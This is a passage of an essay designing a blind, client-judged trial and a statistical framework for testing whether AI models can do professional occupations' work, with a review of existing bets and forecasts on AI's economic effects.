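In each occupation, 100 paying clients would each hire two remote workers for three months, a professional and the AI. The clients would agree to this in advance but would not know which worker was which. At the end, each client would choose one worker to keep at the same price. The AI would pass in that occupation if more than half of the clients chose it and its full cost, including human help, was no higher than the professional's.

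Hiding the AI's identity is difficult. Both workers could write messages and make phone calls through software that gives them the same synthetic voice, and the software could hold back the AI's work until a plausible hour. Because this delay would hide the advantage of the AI's speed, the testers should record speed separately. They should also ask each client to guess which worker was the AI. If at least 59 out of 100 guess correctly, which would happen by luck only about 4% of the time, the disguise has probably failed.

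The trial also has to assign cases by lottery, because an AI that handles only the easy ones will look better than it is. Mann said in the interview that Fin and Intercom resolved 82% of customer service cases without a human, and that people could then concentrate on the harder ones. That may be excellent for the business, but an AI's success rate on the cases it keeps doesn't measure how well it would do the whole job. In the trial, the AI could refer a case to a manager only when the professional could do the same, and the client's time would count as a cost.

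The human labour behind an AI agent's work is easy to hide. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. Over 70,000 people registered within 48 hours, though only 81 agents had connected. An agent might hire someone there to visit a building. A human professional might do the same, but the testers must still count the hired person's time and pay. They must also log any help the developer's engineers give a stuck agent, even if it is unannounced.

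Live work avoids much of the problem of leaked tasks, because an email that a client receives in March can't have been in the training data for a model frozen the previous September. Simulated work is cheaper, but its tasks need to be new and secret. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* has useful rules for such tests. The judge can adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that leaked tasks substantially improved it. The AI's computing, including for failed attempts, also can't cost more than the wages for the same work.

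Clients won't notice every mistake, and an insurer may be satisfied with a worker who underpays its customers. Independent professionals should therefore check a sample of both workers' files without knowing who produced them. The two sides would agree in advance how serious an error has to be to cancel a pass.

### How many occupations

If a model passes a share p of n occupations, the usual 95% margin of error is

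1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the test samples 50 occupations and models pass in about half of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 occupations it is about 7 points. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many occupations and four times the training budget.

| Occupations | Margin near 50% | Clearly more than half | Clearly less than half | Training at $10 million each |
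|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 32 or more | 18 or fewer | $0.5 billion |
| 100 | ±10 points | 60 or more | 40 or fewer | $1 billion |
| 200 | ±7 points | 114 or more | 86 or fewer | $2 billion |

It would make sense to start with 50 occupations and draw another 150 only if the result is close. Checking the results twice raises the chance of a false verdict, so the first check needs stricter thresholds than the table's. Three standard errors would be reasonable, so 36 or more passes would settle the question in the model's favour and 14 or fewer would settle it against the model. If the true share were 20%, the first 50 would settle the question about 94% of the time, but if it were 45%, even 200 would leave it open about two-thirds of the time. I don't think that's a serious defect, because models that can do 45% and 55% of computer work are similar for nearly every practical purpose.

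The verdict on each occupation can also be wrong. Suppose clients' choices lead to the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whether or not the model outperforms people. A model that truly outperforms people in 20% of occupations would then pass in 26% of them on average (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Errors like these move the average result closer to 50% but not past it, so they make the test less decisive without favouring either side.

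### Results that would make each side give way

The same pass mark works for all three claims, but each needs a different system.

| Claim | What the testers put to work | Its defenders win if | Its defenders give way if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Released models are enough | The frozen model in a general-purpose harness, with no occupation-specific training | It passes 36 of the first 50, or 114 of 200 | It passes 14 or fewer of 50, or 86 or fewer of 200 |
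| (b) Existing weights plus vertical post-training are enough | The same weights after training within the budget, in the best harness available | As above | As above, and the $150 million budget rescues few of the ten extra occupations |
| (c) Existing methods plus enough data are enough | A new model trained only with methods on a dated list, within a stated total budget and deadline | As above, with newly drawn occupations | The money or time runs out and the model still falls at or below the lower mark |

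The test of (c) could cost many billions, so researchers could run a cheaper version by training models on increasing amounts of workplace data and plotting the share of occupations each one passes. If ten times as much data raised the share from 20% to 26%, and every further tenfold increase added another six points, reaching 50% would take 100,000 times the original data. The sides could agree beforehand that such a result counts against (c). It wouldn't prove (c) false, because the trend could change with more data, but it would be much better evidence than a defender's assurance that more data would have worked.

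Sceptics should also say in advance which results would change their minds. Patel has claimed that predefined skills can't automate even a single job, though he has since made an exception for predictable jobs. That claim would be refuted if a trained model that kept nothing from one day to the next clearly passed in any other job. His estimate that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped is harder to test, because it concerns jobs lost rather than what a model can do. Still, if a frozen model passed in 20 of the 50 occupations, he would have to explain why so few jobs would disappear, and he has dismissed slow adoption as an explanation, calling it "cope".

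The pass marks don't allow for firms rebuilding workplaces around AI, as factories eventually did around electric motors. Because workplaces can change in this way, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in an essay for the OECD, thought that measuring human-level abilities may be irrelevant to how far AI replaces workers. Zvi Mowshowitz also expects firms to build around what models can do, so a model could fail in most of the 50 occupations and still take over much of their work. The testers could let a few clients in each occupation reorganise a department around the AI, charge the cost to the adaptation budget, and report the results separately.

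### Four arms

A pass after training doesn't show that training caused it. The harness may also have contributed, as it did in the Center for AI Safety's July results. The test can separate the two effects by running the same frozen model in four arms: with only a general-purpose harness, with a harness built for the occupation, with occupation-specific training, and with both.

Only the first and last arms, which test (a) and (b), would need real clients. All four arms could then do copies of the same assignments in a simulation, with professionals judging the results blind. These invented numbers show how many of 50 occupations each arm might pass in the simulation.

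| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose harness | 10 | 15 |
| Harness built for the occupation | 16 | 24 |

The gain of 14 occupations from the first arm to the last comes from both the harness and training, so comparing only those two arms could overstate the effect of training. The better harness alone adds six. Training adds five in the general-purpose harness and eight in the better one, perhaps because a model benefits more from knowing how to use a claims database when it has access to one. If the better harness alone were enough to reach the pass mark, the people who say that only the harness is missing would be right, and (b) would be true of the weights for a rather uninteresting reason.

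Using the same occupations in every arm makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each arm tests the same 50 occupations and, in the better harness, training turns nine failures into passes and one pass into a failure. The net gain is eight occupations, or 16 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If the two arms had used separate samples of 50 occupations, the margin would have been about 19 points, and the same gain could easily have been due to chance.

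### Occupations left out of training

To measure transfer, the testers need results from occupations the model wasn't trained for. They could hold back ten of the 50, but the margin of error on ten is about 31 points. A better method is to divide the 50 into five groups of about ten and train five more versions of the model, each with a different group left out. Every occupation then gets a score from a version trained only on the other groups. Related occupations, such as accountants and auditors, should stay in the same group, because training on one would give the model a lot of practice for the other.

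Suppose the untrained model passes 16 occupations in the better harness and the fully trained model passes 24. If models trained without the occupation they are tested on pass 20, half the gain from training transfers to occupations left out of it. If they pass only 16 or 17, almost none of the gain transfers.

The five extra runs would reuse the exercises, so their only cost would be computing. At the earlier estimate of $480 per exercise, five runs on 80,000 exercises each would cost about $190 million. The professionals would earn about $250 million if each made $100,000 a year, though clients would be paying for work they wanted anyway. Adding $500 million for training and perhaps $50 million for harnesses brings the first stage to about $1 billion.

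### Cheaper evidence

Developers could publish the cost of adapting a model to each occupation, along with its scores before and after. Falling costs in one occupation after another would support (b) long before anyone had tested every occupation. Selective publication would spoil this evidence, since a developer that tried ten occupations might report the two successes and omit the eight failures and their costs. Developers could reduce this problem by registering each attempt before it starts.

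Contracts that pay per completed job provide evidence that is harder to fake. A developer that accepts $20 for each correctly settled insurance claim and pays for the errors risks its own money on the model's reliability. The contract must cover every claim that arrives, or the developer can return the difficult ones. Even then, the developer could have contractors finish the difficult claims or accept a loss for a year to win customers.

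A firm that runs its whole accounts department without staff would be stronger evidence than one that cut the department by half, because the remaining staff might be doing all the hard parts. But an outsider would need to check whether the founder or an outside bookkeeping company is doing the accounts instead. It would also help to know how many firms tried the same thing and then rehired staff.

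I'd most like to see a record of how much work one old model takes over in the years after its release. The released weights don't improve, so any growth has to come from training for particular occupations, better harnesses, cheaper computing, or employers learning to use it. Slow growth at first and fast growth later would suggest that employers had been the obstacle. This is easiest to track with an open-weight model, because a company can replace a private one with its successor under the same product name without announcing it. A decline would be ambiguous, since customers may have moved to something better.

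A test could adapt the "observed exposure" measure from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, which combines what AI could do in theory with what people use Claude for at work, and weights tasks by the time workers spend on them. The measure counts fully automated uses in full and assistance at half. An occupation could therefore score 50% even if Claude never completed a task alone, so a test of the Charter definition would do better to report the automated part separately.

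### Bets and forecasts

People have already bet on related questions. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American GDP per head would grow at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of such growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which name the exact data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also cover close calls and exclude AI systems from the population, even if official statistics one day include them.

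MacAskill's bet is very well written, but it doesn't test the Charter definition. Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked experts to imagine rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts still expected annual economic growth of only about 4%. If they're right, MacAskill could lose even if AI outperformed people at a great deal of work. If he won, that would be strong evidence of transformative AI, but probably not that any particular model frozen in 2026 met the definition.

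The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would remain "normal" until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his reason for using economic indicators, which is that they are measurable, while people can change what terms like AGI mean. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions, and deBoer loses if even one fails. The conditions allow unemployment to reach 18%, but he would lose if any one "occupational category" lost half its jobs. Commenters disagreed about whether that meant a broad group or something as narrow as interpreters and translators. Traders gave him a 60% chance of winning in February 2026.

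Another problem with using unemployment is that AI isn't its only cause. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* describes a bet on whether American unemployment stays below 8% in 2027. Manheim said he bet against this partly because he expects AI soon and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy. He could win because of a recession that AI didn't cause.

Even detailed employment data may not show whether AI caused a decline in jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a Danish study that found a decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but the decline was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged AI use. Another study it cites attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Employment also reacts slowly. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes a forecaster who says that photograph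 processing jobs took five years to fall by half after digital cameras had made them nearly obsolete. The site's median forecast is that total employment will fall by only 4% by 2035.

Questions about ability avoid the delay but have other weaknesses. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's Remote Labor Index question gave about a 22% chance that the best score would reach 50% by the end of the year. Any new model can set the record, so a high score would show progress but not what older weights can do. Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* covered tasks that take a person ten minutes and relied on readers to suggest counterexamples. That method can refute a claim about "all" tasks, but it can't measure whether a model succeeds at "most" of them. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* also requires AI systems to be "deployed at scale",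 so the answer could be "no" just because employers were slow to adopt them.

Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* is closer to the employer's decision because it requires that using an AI worker rather than hiring a person "commonly make sense." But the judge hadn't settled the threshold and was also betting on the answer, though he promised to explain his reasoning and let someone else decide if necessary.

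MacAskill and Moll's contract could be adapted for the trial. The number of occupations passed would replace GDP, and a result between the two marks would trigger the extra 150 draws. They left the neutral arbiter to be chosen later, but I'd also change that and choose one in advance, because two sides that disagree about whether AGI has arrived will find it much easier to agree on an arbiter before anyone knows the results.
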